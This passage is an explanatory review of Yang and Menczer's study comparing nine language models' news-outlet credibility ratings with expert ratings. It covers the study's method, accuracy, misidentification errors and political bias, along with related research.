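# Yang and Menczer's study of how language models rate the credibility of news sources

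## How the study was designed and what it measured against

A credibility rating scores how reliable a news outlet is as a whole, rather than judging one article or claim. Journalists and fact-checkers have mostly produced these ratings by hand. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer began testing whether large language models (LLMs) could do the same job. These systems, which include the ones behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to produce text. The latest version of the work, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2025), compares nine models' answers with experts' ratings of more than 7,000 news websites.

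Yang earned a doctorate at Indiana University and spent two years at Northeastern University. Binghamton University's page *Kaicheng Yang* now lists Yang as an assistant professor. Menczer works at Indiana's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), which Indiana University announced as a $6 million center for studying how information and misinformation spread online. The Observatory also builds public tools, including Fakey, a game that teaches media literacy with articles from low-credibility sources. OSoMe (2026) updated Fakey in October.

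A game like that needs a list of low-credibility sources, and so does much research on misinformation. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that fact-checkers can assess only a small fraction of what people post each day. Researchers therefore often score the outlet and apply that score to everything it publishes. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, for example, used ratings of news sites to distinguish high-quality from low-quality links in posts from seven social media platforms. Platforms can use the same scores to label or rank posts. AI search engines face a related problem because they must choose which pages to draw on before they write an answer.

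Two of the best-known raters are NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). NewsGuard is a company whose journalists score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, these include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and keeps news apart from opinion. Researchers usually treat sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, analysts write a detailed report on each site, contact the publisher for comment before publication, and have several colleagues review the report. The company covers more than 35,000 sources and has to keep rechecking them because their owners and content change. MBFC is a website that grades outlets on factual reporting and political leaning. Its factual score runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), with 40% of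 the weight on failed fact checks, 25% each on sourcing and transparency, and 10% on one-sidedness.

In both cases somebody has to read the outlet, which is slow and costly. Yang and Menczer consider expert rating unsustainable because there are too many sites for the available experts. A model can score any domain name in seconds.

### Three versions of the study

Yang and Menczer posted the first version, "Large language models can rate news outlet credibility", on April 1, 2023. It tested only ChatGPT. A revision in August 2024 covered eight models, and the February 2025 version, which appeared at that year's ACM Web Science Conference, covered nine. By then the title was "Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models".

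The nine models in the 2025 paper came from three companies. The last column of the table gives each model's rating of reuters.com, the site of the international news agency.

| Model | Company | Version in the paper | Rating of reuters.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 0.95 |
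| o1-mini | OpenAI | o1-mini-2024-09-12 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | gemini-1.5-flash-001 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | gemini-1.0-pro-001 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 8 billion parameters | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 70 billion parameters | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion parameters | 0.9 |

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI does not publish this count, so Yang and Menczer inferred from price and response time that GPT-4o mini was the smallest of its family and GPT-4 the largest. They left o1-mini out of this ordering because, unlike the others, it generates a chain of reasoning before it answers. The o1-mini version they used is dated after the paper's August 2024 revision, so that revision could not have included it.

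One row lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with the identifier gemini-1.0-pro-001, which belongs to an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. This may be a typing error, or Yang and Menczer may have queried the older model by mistake. Either way, the results listed under Gemini 1.5 Pro deserve some caution.

### From domain name to rating

Yang and Menczer started with 11,520 websites that Lin and colleagues had scored. Some had gone offline, so they kept only the 7,523 that also appeared in Tranco's September 2022 ranking of the 5.5 million most popular websites. This filter probably removed some live but obscure sites along with the dead ones, which would tilt the sample toward sites that are likely to appear in a model's training text.

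Yang and Menczer began each query with a one-line role: "You are an assistant to determine the credibility of websites." They then told the model to rate a domain name from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high) and add a short explanation. The model was to return −1 if it had "no knowledge" of the site, and otherwise give its best estimate. The query contained no headline, article or search result, so the experiment measures what a model has retained from training. An AI search engine would normally also have the page's content, which Yang and Menczer concede could improve the ratings.

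The instruction also included a dummy answer to show the required format, with a rating of 0.5 for an example site "known to post credible content". That rating is slightly odd for that description, and Yang and Menczer report no test of whether it pulled ratings toward the middle. They also did not try other ways of asking, such as a yes-or-no question or a choice between two outlets. When a reply was in the wrong format, they repeated the query until they got a usable one.

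Yang and Menczer set the "temperature" of every model to zero. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece, and temperature controls how much chance affects which one it picks. At zero, the model always picks the most probable piece, so the same question should yield nearly the same answer on every run. This makes the ratings repeatable, but it hides how much they would vary under the settings ordinary users have. In a separate round on 2,683 of the sites, Yang and Menczer added a sentence giving the model a political identity.

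Reuters was an easy case, with a combined expert score of 1.00, the top of the experts' scale. Yang and Menczer write that the models other than GPT-4o all scored it "over 0.9", although four of the nine gave exactly 0.9. The models' explanations are nearly interchangeable, and eight of the nine include the phrase "well-established".

To compare thousands of such answers with the experts' scores, Yang and Menczer used the Spearman correlation, written ρ. It measures how far two raters put the same items in the same order, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Take five invented outlets:

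| Outlet | Experts' score | Experts' rank | Model's score | Model's rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | 4 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.10 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 1 |

When there are no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of outlets. The sum here is 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the model had swapped A with C instead of with B, the sum would have been 10 and ρ would have been 0.5, the average correlation Yang and Menczer found between models and experts.

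ρ compares only the order in which the model and the experts rank the outlets. The model gives outlet E a score of 0.60 where the experts give 0.10, a serious misjudgment, yet E moves by only one place. A model that scored every outlet 0.2 too high would still reach a ρ of 1. Yang and Menczer chose the measure because alternatives such as the percentage of correct answers need a cut-off between credible and not credible, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. That is a fair reason, but a platform that wanted to act on every outlet below some score would also need to know how accurate the scores themselves are.

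### The experts' ratings as a yardstick

Lin and colleagues built their list from six sets of ratings. NewsGuard supplied 8,178 sites and MBFC 3,216. Another 4,767 came from Lasser and colleagues, who had merged several organizations' lists of problematic sites. The Iffy index, a list of unreliable sources, added 1,388. Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts score articles for reliability and bias, contributed 283. The smallest set held 60 sites that eight professional fact-checkers had rated for an earlier study.

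Correlations (ρ) between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.90 on the sites they both rated. Lin and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems right for most pairs, though 0.32 is low. Raters could still disagree widely about a single outlet. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the left-leaning site Common Dreams got 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Its combined score is 0.54, close to Fox News's 0.53.

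Most sites lacked a score from at least one source, so Lin and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the missing ratings from the existing ones, a method called imputation. They generated several completed data sets and kept the one in which the sources correlated best. This choice favors agreement, but it does not affect the range of 0.32 to 0.90, which comes from the original scores. They then used principal component analysis to combine the sources' ratings into a single score for each site, weighting them to capture as much of the variation as possible. This score accounts for 68% of the variation in the data. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* has since applied a similar approach to 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries.

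The makeup of the combined score affects everything Yang and Menczer measured with it. The published score leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company does not allow others to publish aggregates that include them; Lin and colleagues say the results are very similar when they are included. MBFC's ratings, on the other hand, count several times. The analysis used 16 columns of ratings, four of them from MBFC: accuracy, lack of bias, and the mean and minimum of those two. The Iffy index makes a fifth, since it consists of sites to which MBFC gave a low credibility grade. Without NewsGuard's single column, a third of the remaining 15 come from MBFC's ratings. Lack of bias is also an odd thing to include in a measure of reliability. Ad Fontes's columns include it too, so an accurate outlet can lose marks just for having a strong political line.

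MBFC also has the most determined critics. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) found mentions of it in 372 of the 10,642 papers they traced through citations. None of the 372 adequately described the ratings as one person's opinions. According to MBFC's "About" page, one man, Dave Van Zandt, owns and runs the site and makes all final editorial decisions. He is not a journalist, and the page describes the method as "not a tested scientific method". The same complaint applies to Yang and Menczer, who write that organizations such as NewsGuard and MBFC employ teams of professional fact-checkers and media literacy experts.

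Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also criticize MBFC's method. MBFC does not explain its percentage weights, and it sorts scores into bands of unequal width and publishes only the bands. One-sidedness lowers an outlet's factual score, which assumes that centrist reporting is more factual. The credibility grade also gives three points to a "least biased" outlet but only one to an outlet on the left or right. More than a third of the political scale rests on economic ideology, with full government ownership of industry at the far left, yet MBFC places *Arab News*, which it describes as propaganda for the oil state of Saudi Arabia, right of center. MBFC introduced most of these rubrics in 2025, whereas Lin and colleagues collected their MBFC scores in November 2022. The details of the newer rubrics therefore do not apply directly to Yang and Menczer's benchmark, but the earlier method was even less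 detailed.

The obvious defense of MBFC is that its scores agree with those of other raters. If they were one man's whims, they should not match the scores of NewsGuard's journalists. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues reply that the raters agree because each seeks neutrality by sampling the views of average people, so they all record the same conventional wisdom about the press. This is unconvincing as a description of NewsGuard, because an analyst can check whether a site corrects its errors, whatever the public thinks of the site.

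Agreement among raters is good evidence against errors peculiar to one rater, but much weaker evidence against errors they share, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The six raters are also not fully independent, because the Iffy index repeats MBFC's judgments. Shared prejudice is unlikely to explain why Reuters ranks at the top of the list and Natural News, which the raters score near zero, at the bottom. But for outlets in the middle, and for partisan outlets that get their facts right, a common preference for the political center could shift the scores without lowering the agreement. Checking a sample of articles from each outlet would be a more direct test, but Lin and colleagues consider article-by-article checking too slow and expensive. Without it, either the model or the experts could be wrong when they disagree about an outlet like Common Dreams.

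## How closely the models' ratings match the experts'

In the 2023 preprint, ChatGPT rated 7,282 of the 7,523 sites (97%) in about two hours for about $3. Its ratings had a correlation (ρ) of 0.54 with the combined expert ratings, 0.51 with NewsGuard's scores and 0.60 with MBFC's.

That is a real but loose match. If the scores followed a bell curve, a ρ of 0.54 would mean that ChatGPT put roughly two out of three pairs of outlets in the same order as the experts, where coin tosses would get one in two. Expert raters come closer to each other. NewsGuard and MBFC correlate at 0.81, according to a figure from Lin and colleagues that Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, cite. (That figure compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks, so it is only roughly comparable.)

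The match was weaker for Italian-language outlets, perhaps because ChatGPT's training text contained less about them. Satirical sites were a special case because they publish false stories as jokes. ChatGPT recognized 41 of 53 as satire.

### Refusals and mistaken identity

A model can rate a site it has no information about, so high coverage is not necessarily a good sign. In the 2025 paper, larger models returned −1, the code for "no knowledge", more often than smaller ones from the same company. The Llama models rated more sites than OpenAI's or Google's. Only 3,077 sites, 41% of the list, received a rating from all nine models.

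Yang and Menczer suspected that most of the sites the models didn't rate were obscure. They split the list into ten equal groups by popularity and found that every model rated a smaller share of the less popular sites.

Yang and Menczer then picked 200 sites at random and checked the models' answers by hand, counting only unambiguous errors. Some answers linked a site to the wrong organization, and others rated a site the model had failed to identify. Smaller models made more of these errors than larger ones from the same company, and Llama and Gemini models made more than OpenAI's. So at least some of the extra ratings from smaller models were guesses.

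For example, aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but the better-known Animal Legal Defense Fund uses the same initials and has the address aldf.org.

| Model | Rating of aldf.com | Organization named in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |
| GPT-4o | −1 | none |
| GPT-4 | −1 | none |
| o1-mini | 0.7 | American Lebanese Democratic Federation |
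| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | Animal Legal Defense Fund |

None of the nine models identified the site. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. The largest Llama model made the same mistake as the smallest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the site a perfect score, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash declined to rate it. Four models gave the same rating, 0.8, and all four described the wrong organization.

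Later models make similar errors. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 27B about gooddaytemple.com, a site that MBFC rates as having low credibility. The model described a California charity with a four-star rating from a charity evaluator and rated the site's credibility as medium. Eldifrawi and colleagues classed the description as a hallucination, meaning content the model made up.

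### Agreement with experts and among models

On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts', ranging from 0.45 to 0.55 across models. The models agreed more closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.79 between any two. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that means two models would rank about four in five pairs of sites in the same order.

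The abstract of the August 2024 revision gives the average correlation with experts as 0.59, but the eight values in the paper's results average 0.54. Comparing abstracts therefore makes the fall between versions look steeper than it was. The actual drop, from 0.54 to 0.50, is too large to come from adding o1-mini alone. It probably also reflects the reduction in the common set of sites from 3,606 to 3,077.

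Bigger models were not reliably more accurate. The 2024 revision also gives each model's correlation with the experts on all the sites that model rated. This correlation rose with size for the three Llama models (0.44, 0.51 and 0.57), but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro were almost level, at 0.52 and 0.51. Training in step-by-step reasoning did not help o1-mini, which is not very surprising, since a bare domain name gives a model little to reason about. One small model is also weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

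A site's popularity had no clear effect on how accurately the models rated it, although it strongly affected whether they rated it at all. Yang and Menczer could measure accuracy only where a model gave a rating, so their measure leaves out many of the unfamiliar sites that the model would have rated least accurately. The result therefore doesn't show that models would rate obscure sites accurately if they had to rate all of them.

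The gap between the two averages also appears outside the United States. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, tested nine models from the same three companies on the country's 20 most popular outlets. They collected their own ratings from journalism experts, so any flaws in Lin and colleagues' list cannot explain the result. The models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.72 and with the experts' at 0.45. Twenty outlets is a very small sample, so the exact figures could easily change with a different selection.

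### Why the models agree with each other

Yang and Menczer suggest that a model summarizes the descriptions of an outlet in its training data. The stock phrases in the models' explanations are some evidence for this, since they read like someone else's profile of a newspaper. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, so their models would produce similar summaries.

If that is right, agreement among models is weak evidence that they are accurate. Two models that each correlate with the experts at 0.50 would correlate with each other at about 0.25 (0.50 × 0.50) if they shared only what the experts' scores also capture and otherwise erred independently. The actual correlation is 0.79, so the models must share a great deal that the experts' scores do not capture.

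Some of that shared material could be correct. The experts' list has weaknesses, especially for partisan outlets, and the models may have picked up accurate information that it lacks. But they may equally have picked up the same mistakes, as with aldf.com. The correlations cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and averaging the nine models' ratings would not remove an error that all nine make.

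Liao and Cao (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Brand-as-Memory* that models store outlets' reputations. They tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They used screenshots of six neutral news articles and changed only the name at the top of the page, using eight real outlets. They asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and measured how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no".

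In the main model Liao and Cao tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds favored "yes" by more than 500 to 1 when the page carried *The New York Times*'s name. When the same articles carried the *National Enquirer*'s name, the odds were about 100 to 1 against "yes". The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated with MBFC's ratings at 0.88, but with so few outlets, the uncertainty range runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The correlation is much higher than Yang and Menczer's figures, but the outlets were famous, and Liao and Cao had chosen four reputable and four disreputable ones.

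The effect was also much stronger in one model than in another of about the same size, a difference Liao and Cao attribute to training data. That fits Yang and Menczer's hypothesis, although two models can differ in other ways. A direct test would be to change the information about an outlet in the training text and check whether the model's rating changes.

### When the model can read the homepage

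Yang and Menczer gave the models only each outlet's web address. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) instead gave six models the text of each outlet's homepage. The six included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, all of which Yang and Menczer had also tested. Each model had to label 2,286 English-language sites as reliable or unreliable, with no definition of either word. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of them reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

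The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, with GPT-4o mini wrongly labeling 32% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Loru and colleagues also compared the labels with MBFC's credibility grades for 916 of the sites. Accuracy was often above 90% for sites that MBFC graded high or low, but GPT-4o mini labeled 75% of the medium-credibility sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 77%.

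Reading the homepage improved the models' ratings only modestly. Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only the web address and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both false alarms and misses. Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, while GPT scored 0.79 and 0.77. Most of the models' success apparently came from what they had already learned about the outlets, or from clues in the address.

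Loru and colleagues argue more broadly that a model can match the experts' answers through associations between words, without applying any standard of good journalism. As evidence, they cite the keywords each model gave when asked to explain its labels. For reliable sites, the keywords concerned neutrality, transparency and factual reporting. For unreliable ones, "misinformation" and "conspiracy" were common, and the terms the models picked out from those homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". A politician's name is not evidence of whether a story is true, so a model that relied on such words would often be right for a bad reason. Loru and colleagues call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking.

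The argument is plausible, but the keywords don't prove it. A model generates them to justify its label, and they may not be what produced it. Loru and colleagues themselves call them indirect evidence. The gain from homepage text may also be small because a homepage rarely shows whether an outlet corrects its errors or discloses its owners, both of which NewsGuard checks. Even a careful reader might learn little from it.

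Loru and colleagues' experiment with people supports this second reading. They had 50 volunteers without expert training assess Italian news sites by browsing the homepage and up to two articles, then compared the results with those of a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash that followed the same steps. On the 27 sites that both assessed, the volunteers' verdicts did not meaningfully match NewsGuard's. Gemini flagged every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. People who read the pages and thought about them did no better than the model, so the experts' advantage probably comes from their procedure and the time they spend on each site.

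How a model reaches its answer still matters when an outlet changes, because a rating based on old descriptions could stay high for years after a respected newspaper's new owner dismisses its reporters.

### Asking questions instead of asking for a rating

In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 18 questions that a fact-checker might ask about each outlet. Six were about factual reporting, and the rest were about the outlet's stance on public figures, countries and issues, such as whether it was pro-Trump or what position it took on climate change. The researchers then trained a separate, simple text classifier to predict MBFC's factuality grade (low, mixed or high) from the wording of the answers.

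The classifier got 80.6% of the grades right. When Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the grade directly, it got 51.0% right, which is worse than the 57.1% from answering "high" every time. The classifier's information also came from GPT-3.5, so a poor direct rating does not mean the model lacks useful information about the outlet.

Part of the gain, however, comes from training on MBFC's own grades. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 was too strict. MBFC agreed with 93% of its high grades, but it gave that grade to only 53% of the outlets MBFC graded high. A classifier trained on thousands of MBFC's grades can learn the thresholds MBFC uses, whereas GPT-3.5 graded outlets without those examples. The 80.6% therefore measures how well the method reproduces MBFC's grades, and any errors in those grades carry over into the training.

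Mujahid and colleagues wrote their own questions about factuality and used MBFC's criteria only to predict political leaning. For leaning, they gave GPT-3.5 MBFC's definitions of left and right and asked where each outlet stood on 16 policy areas. Their best classifier using those answers correctly labeled 93.5% of outlets as left, center or right, compared with 90.2% for the best one trained without them. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for factuality by having a model apply a fact-checker's own criteria on sourcing or failed fact checks. Mujahid and colleagues list it as future work.

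They also found that errors clustered among less popular outlets and that accuracy was lower outside the United States. The popularity finding appears to conflict with Yang and Menczer, who saw no clear effect of popularity on accuracy. The results probably differ because the classifier had to grade every outlet, including those GPT-3.5 had little information about.

### Newer models

The models Yang and Menczer tested are now at least two years old, and no one appears to have repeated the full comparison to measure how accurate models released in 2026 are.

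The nearest substitute is a small test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Eldifrawi and colleagues used as a baseline for their own system. GPT-5.5 sorted 300 outlets into MBFC's low, medium and high credibility classes, with up to five articles from each as evidence. It got 58.9% right, where random guessing would get about 33%. On 60 outlets with recent content, half of them new sites, it got 55.7% right from its own knowledge. Eldifrawi and colleagues write that the 58.9% result aligns with Yang and Menczer's, but a percentage of correct labels can't confirm a rank correlation, or the reverse, because they measure different things.

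Their own system, which isn't given the outlet's name, did much better, with 88.4% on the 300 outlets and 92% on the 60. Meta's Llama 3.3 assesses each article for accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, using Google results to check accuracy. The system gives recent articles more weight and passes the totals to a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits that ends in a credibility class. The tree was trained on MBFC's labels, which gives it the same advantage over GPT-5.5 that Mujahid and colleagues' classifier had over GPT-3.5. The system also needs enough articles from each outlet. The data set had only one Fox News article, which was neutral and accurate, and the system rated Fox News highly credible, while MBFC rates its credibility low. Still, the results suggest that checking articles can add a good deal to the information a model already has about an outlet from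 its training.

A newer model may also fail to use what it has learned about outlets. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site had given a particular answer and asked again. The 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable on Lin and colleagues' scale, so a model that took reliability into account should have moved its answers further toward those from the reliable sites.

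The models barely favored reliable sites. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at moving toward answers closer to the truth, but no better at favoring reliable sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions helped, such as telling the model to rate the source's reliability before reconsidering its answer.

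## Political bias in the ratings

A model can rank outlets in much the same order as the experts and still favor one political side. For example, if it scored every right-leaning outlet slightly too low, its correlation with the experts would barely fall. Yang and Menczer therefore tested separately for political bias, using only outlets whose U.S. audience had a measurable partisan lean.

### Sorting outlets into left and right

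The political labels came from scores that Robertson, Jiang and colleagues built to study search results in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018). They matched more than half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registration records and looked at which sites those voters linked to. Scores range from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for a site that only Republicans shared. The score compares the fraction of each party's voters who shared a site, so a site doesn't look left-leaning just because the sample contains more Democrats. Robertson and colleagues dropped sites with fewer than 50 shares.

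Of the sites with expert ratings, 2,683 also had an audience score. Yang and Menczer set the dividing line between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets at zero. Moving the line to 0.058, a threshold from earlier work, gave similar results.

MBFC judges both an outlet's politics and its reliability, so its political labels could carry the same prejudices as its credibility scores. Audience scores have the advantage of coming from a separate source, the sharing habits of Twitter users. But they reflect who likes an outlet rather than what it publishes. Because the dividing line is zero, an outlet that Democrats share slightly more often than Republicans do counts as left-leaning, just as an openly partisan one does. This probably blurs the difference between left- and right-leaning outlets. The scores are also several years older than the models.

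### The rating bias score

Left-leaning outlets in the sample tend to have higher expert ratings, so even a model that matched the experts perfectly would look biased in a simple comparison of its average ratings for left and right. To avoid this, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating of each outlet from the model's. The resulting rating bias score is positive when the model rates an outlet higher than the experts do and negative when it rates the outlet lower.

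Take two invented outlets and two invented models:

| | Experts | Model A | Bias score, A | Model B | Bias score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Right-leaning outlet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Gap between them | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Both models rate the left-leaning outlet much higher. Model A's gap matches the experts' 0.30, so its bias scores are zero. Model B's gap is 0.10 wider, and Yang and Menczer count that extra 0.10 as a liberal bias.

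For each model, Yang and Menczer used a t-test to compare the average bias scores of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. They called a gap between the two averages statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05).

### Default ratings and partisan roles

Yang and Menczer write in the abstract that all the models show a liberal bias by default, that is, without a political identity. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, since seven of the nine models significantly favored left-leaning outlets, but the difference was not significant for GPT-4 and o1-mini. The direction of the bias fits other work, including Loru and colleagues' finding that models misjudged reliable right-leaning outlets more often.

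In the role experiment, Yang and Menczer told each model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican "on the US political spectrum".

All nine models favored right-leaning outlets when given the Republican role, and all except o1-mini favored left-leaning outlets when given the Democratic role. The Independent role produced no significant bias in five models and a liberal bias in four. In the August 2024 revision, which covered eight models, every model's default ratings were closest to its Independent ratings, then to its Democratic ratings, and furthest from its Republican ratings.

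So a single sentence could reverse the direction of a model's bias, which suggests that its ratings do not come from one fixed view of each outlet. It seems more likely that the training text contains both parties' views of the press and that the role changes which one the model reproduces. Yang and Menczer likewise suggest that models can reflect the views of people with different ideologies, which matters for assistants tailored to a user's politics. But they did not compare the role ratings with those of actual Democrats and Republicans, so the models may have been reproducing caricatures.

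### Whether less bias means more accuracy

Yang and Menczer next asked whether more bias meant less accuracy across 36 combinations of nine models and four settings. Among the combinations that favored the right, those with stronger bias had lower correlations with the experts' ratings (ρ = −0.67, p = 0.02). There was no clear relationship among those that favored the left (ρ = 0.18, p = 0.38).

This asymmetry may come from the experts' ratings rather than from a special effect of right-wing bias. The experts rate left-leaning outlets higher on average, so raising those outlets' ratings further leaves much of the experts' order intact, while raising the ratings of right-leaning outlets moves many of them past outlets that the experts rated higher. The right-favoring group also consists largely of Republican roles, so it provides little evidence of how a milder conservative bias would affect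 a model without a role.

For each model, Yang and Menczer also averaged the ratings from the Democratic and Republican roles, and then the ratings from all three roles, with equal weights. They took the idea from a 2019 experiment in which Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked ordinary people to rate news sources. People's ratings differed with their politics, but the combined ratings from both sides correlated strongly with the experts' ratings.

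In most cases the averages across roles were more accurate than either party's role alone, but only slightly more accurate than the Independent role. In the 2024 revision, the three-role average was the most accurate setting for four models and the Independent role was the most accurate for the other four, though the differences were small. The 2025 text gives the most accurate setting for only eight of its nine models.

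Averaging the three roles' ratings gives only a small gain, which is not surprising. Averaging helps most when raters make different mistakes. Two people with different politics will usually have read different things, but the three roles all draw on the same model, so they probably share most of its mistakes. Asking once with the Independent role takes a third as many queries and works about as well.

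### How large the default bias is

Yang and Menczer report the default bias as a t-statistic, which is the gap between the two groups' average bias scores divided by its standard error (roughly, how much the gap would vary by chance from one sample to another). A large t-statistic means the gap is easy to detect, but the gap may still be small, because with more than 2,000 outlets even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

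With enough outlets, a bias too small to matter in practice can still be statistically significant, a problem Yang and Menczer don't discuss. As an invented example, suppose a model rates 1,300 left-leaning and 1,300 right-leaning outlets, and its bias scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If it favors the left by an average of 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, the standard error is about 0.008 and the t-statistic is about 2.5, above the significance threshold of roughly 2. Yet a difference of 0.02 would hardly matter to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular outlet.

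If the same model rated half as many outlets, the t-statistic would fall to 1.8 and the same bias would no longer be significant. GPT-4 returned "no knowledge" more often than OpenAI's smaller GPT models, so its nonsignificant result could partly reflect a smaller sample. That result does not show that GPT-4 is unbiased, or even that it is less biased than the seven models with significant results.

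The t-statistics are more useful for comparing settings within one model, where the outlets are mostly the same. For GPT-4o mini, the 2024 revision reports p < 0.05 in the default configuration and p < 0.001 when the model is given either party's role, so the default bias looks weaker than the bias a role produces. Judging whether the default bias matters in practice would require the average gap in rating points.

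### Whether the bias is political

A second problem that Yang and Menczer don't discuss is how widely a model spreads its ratings. A model with no political preference might still exaggerate, placing every outlet one and a half times as far from 0.5 as the experts do. In the invented example above, it would raise the left-leaning outlet from 0.80 to 0.95, for a bias score of +0.15, and leave the right-leaning outlet at 0.50, for a bias score of 0. The model would appear to favor the left although it applied the same rule to both outlets.

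Random error has the opposite effect. The more a model guesses, the less its ratings distinguish between good outlets and bad ones, and the closer together the two groups' averages move. This makes the right-leaning group, which the experts rate lower, look favored. For a model with no political preference, the two effects combine roughly as follows, where "spread" means the standard deviation:

model's gap ≈ experts' gap × correlation with experts × (model's spread ÷ experts' spread)

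An apparent liberal bias arises only if the model's gap is larger than the experts'. At a correlation of 0.5, about the average in Yang and Menczer's main test, that would require the model's ratings to be more than twice as spread out as the experts'. This seems unlikely for seven different models, so exaggeration probably doesn't explain the default bias. However, less exaggeration would be enough if the correlation is higher among the 2,683 partisan outlets, which it could be. Comparing left- and right-leaning outlets that the experts scored the same would be a simple check.

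Any slant in the experts' ratings also distorts the bias score. Suppose a right-leaning outlet deserves 0.60, but the experts and the model both give it 0.50. Its bias score is zero, even though both ratings are too low. If the experts are too hard on the right, as many conservatives believe, Yang and Menczer's test understates the models' liberal bias. The test would overstate that bias only if the experts were too generous to the right or too hard on the left.

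There is some evidence against a large slant. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mohsen Mosleh, Jennifer Allen and David Rand used the same expert list and also found that right-leaning outlets tended to get lower ratings. They consider ideological bias an unlikely cause because politically balanced groups of ordinary people produce similar ratings. Jula Lühring and colleagues studied NewsGuard's ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries and, according to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), concluded that the company was unlikely to have an inherent bias against conservative sources. Lühring's explanation is that the United States has many right-wing sites that don't follow professional editorial practices.

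Both arguments seem reasonable, but neither rules out a modest slant. The NewsGuard result is only indirect evidence, because the list Yang and Menczer used leaves out NewsGuard's scores. A high correlation between crowds and experts could also hide a small shift against one side, for the same reason Yang and Menczer needed a separate bias test. Rand and Jana Lasser, one of Lühring's co-authors, also helped to compile the list, so the people making these arguments are not entirely detached from it.

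### Closeness to the experts as an explanation

In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) give a different account of the models' apparent liberal bias. They asked three models to rate 47 well-known outlets, 27 from the United States and 20 from Germany. The models were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B and Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral. To reduce the influence of any one wording, they used two phrasings in both English and German, repeated every query ten times and averaged the answers.

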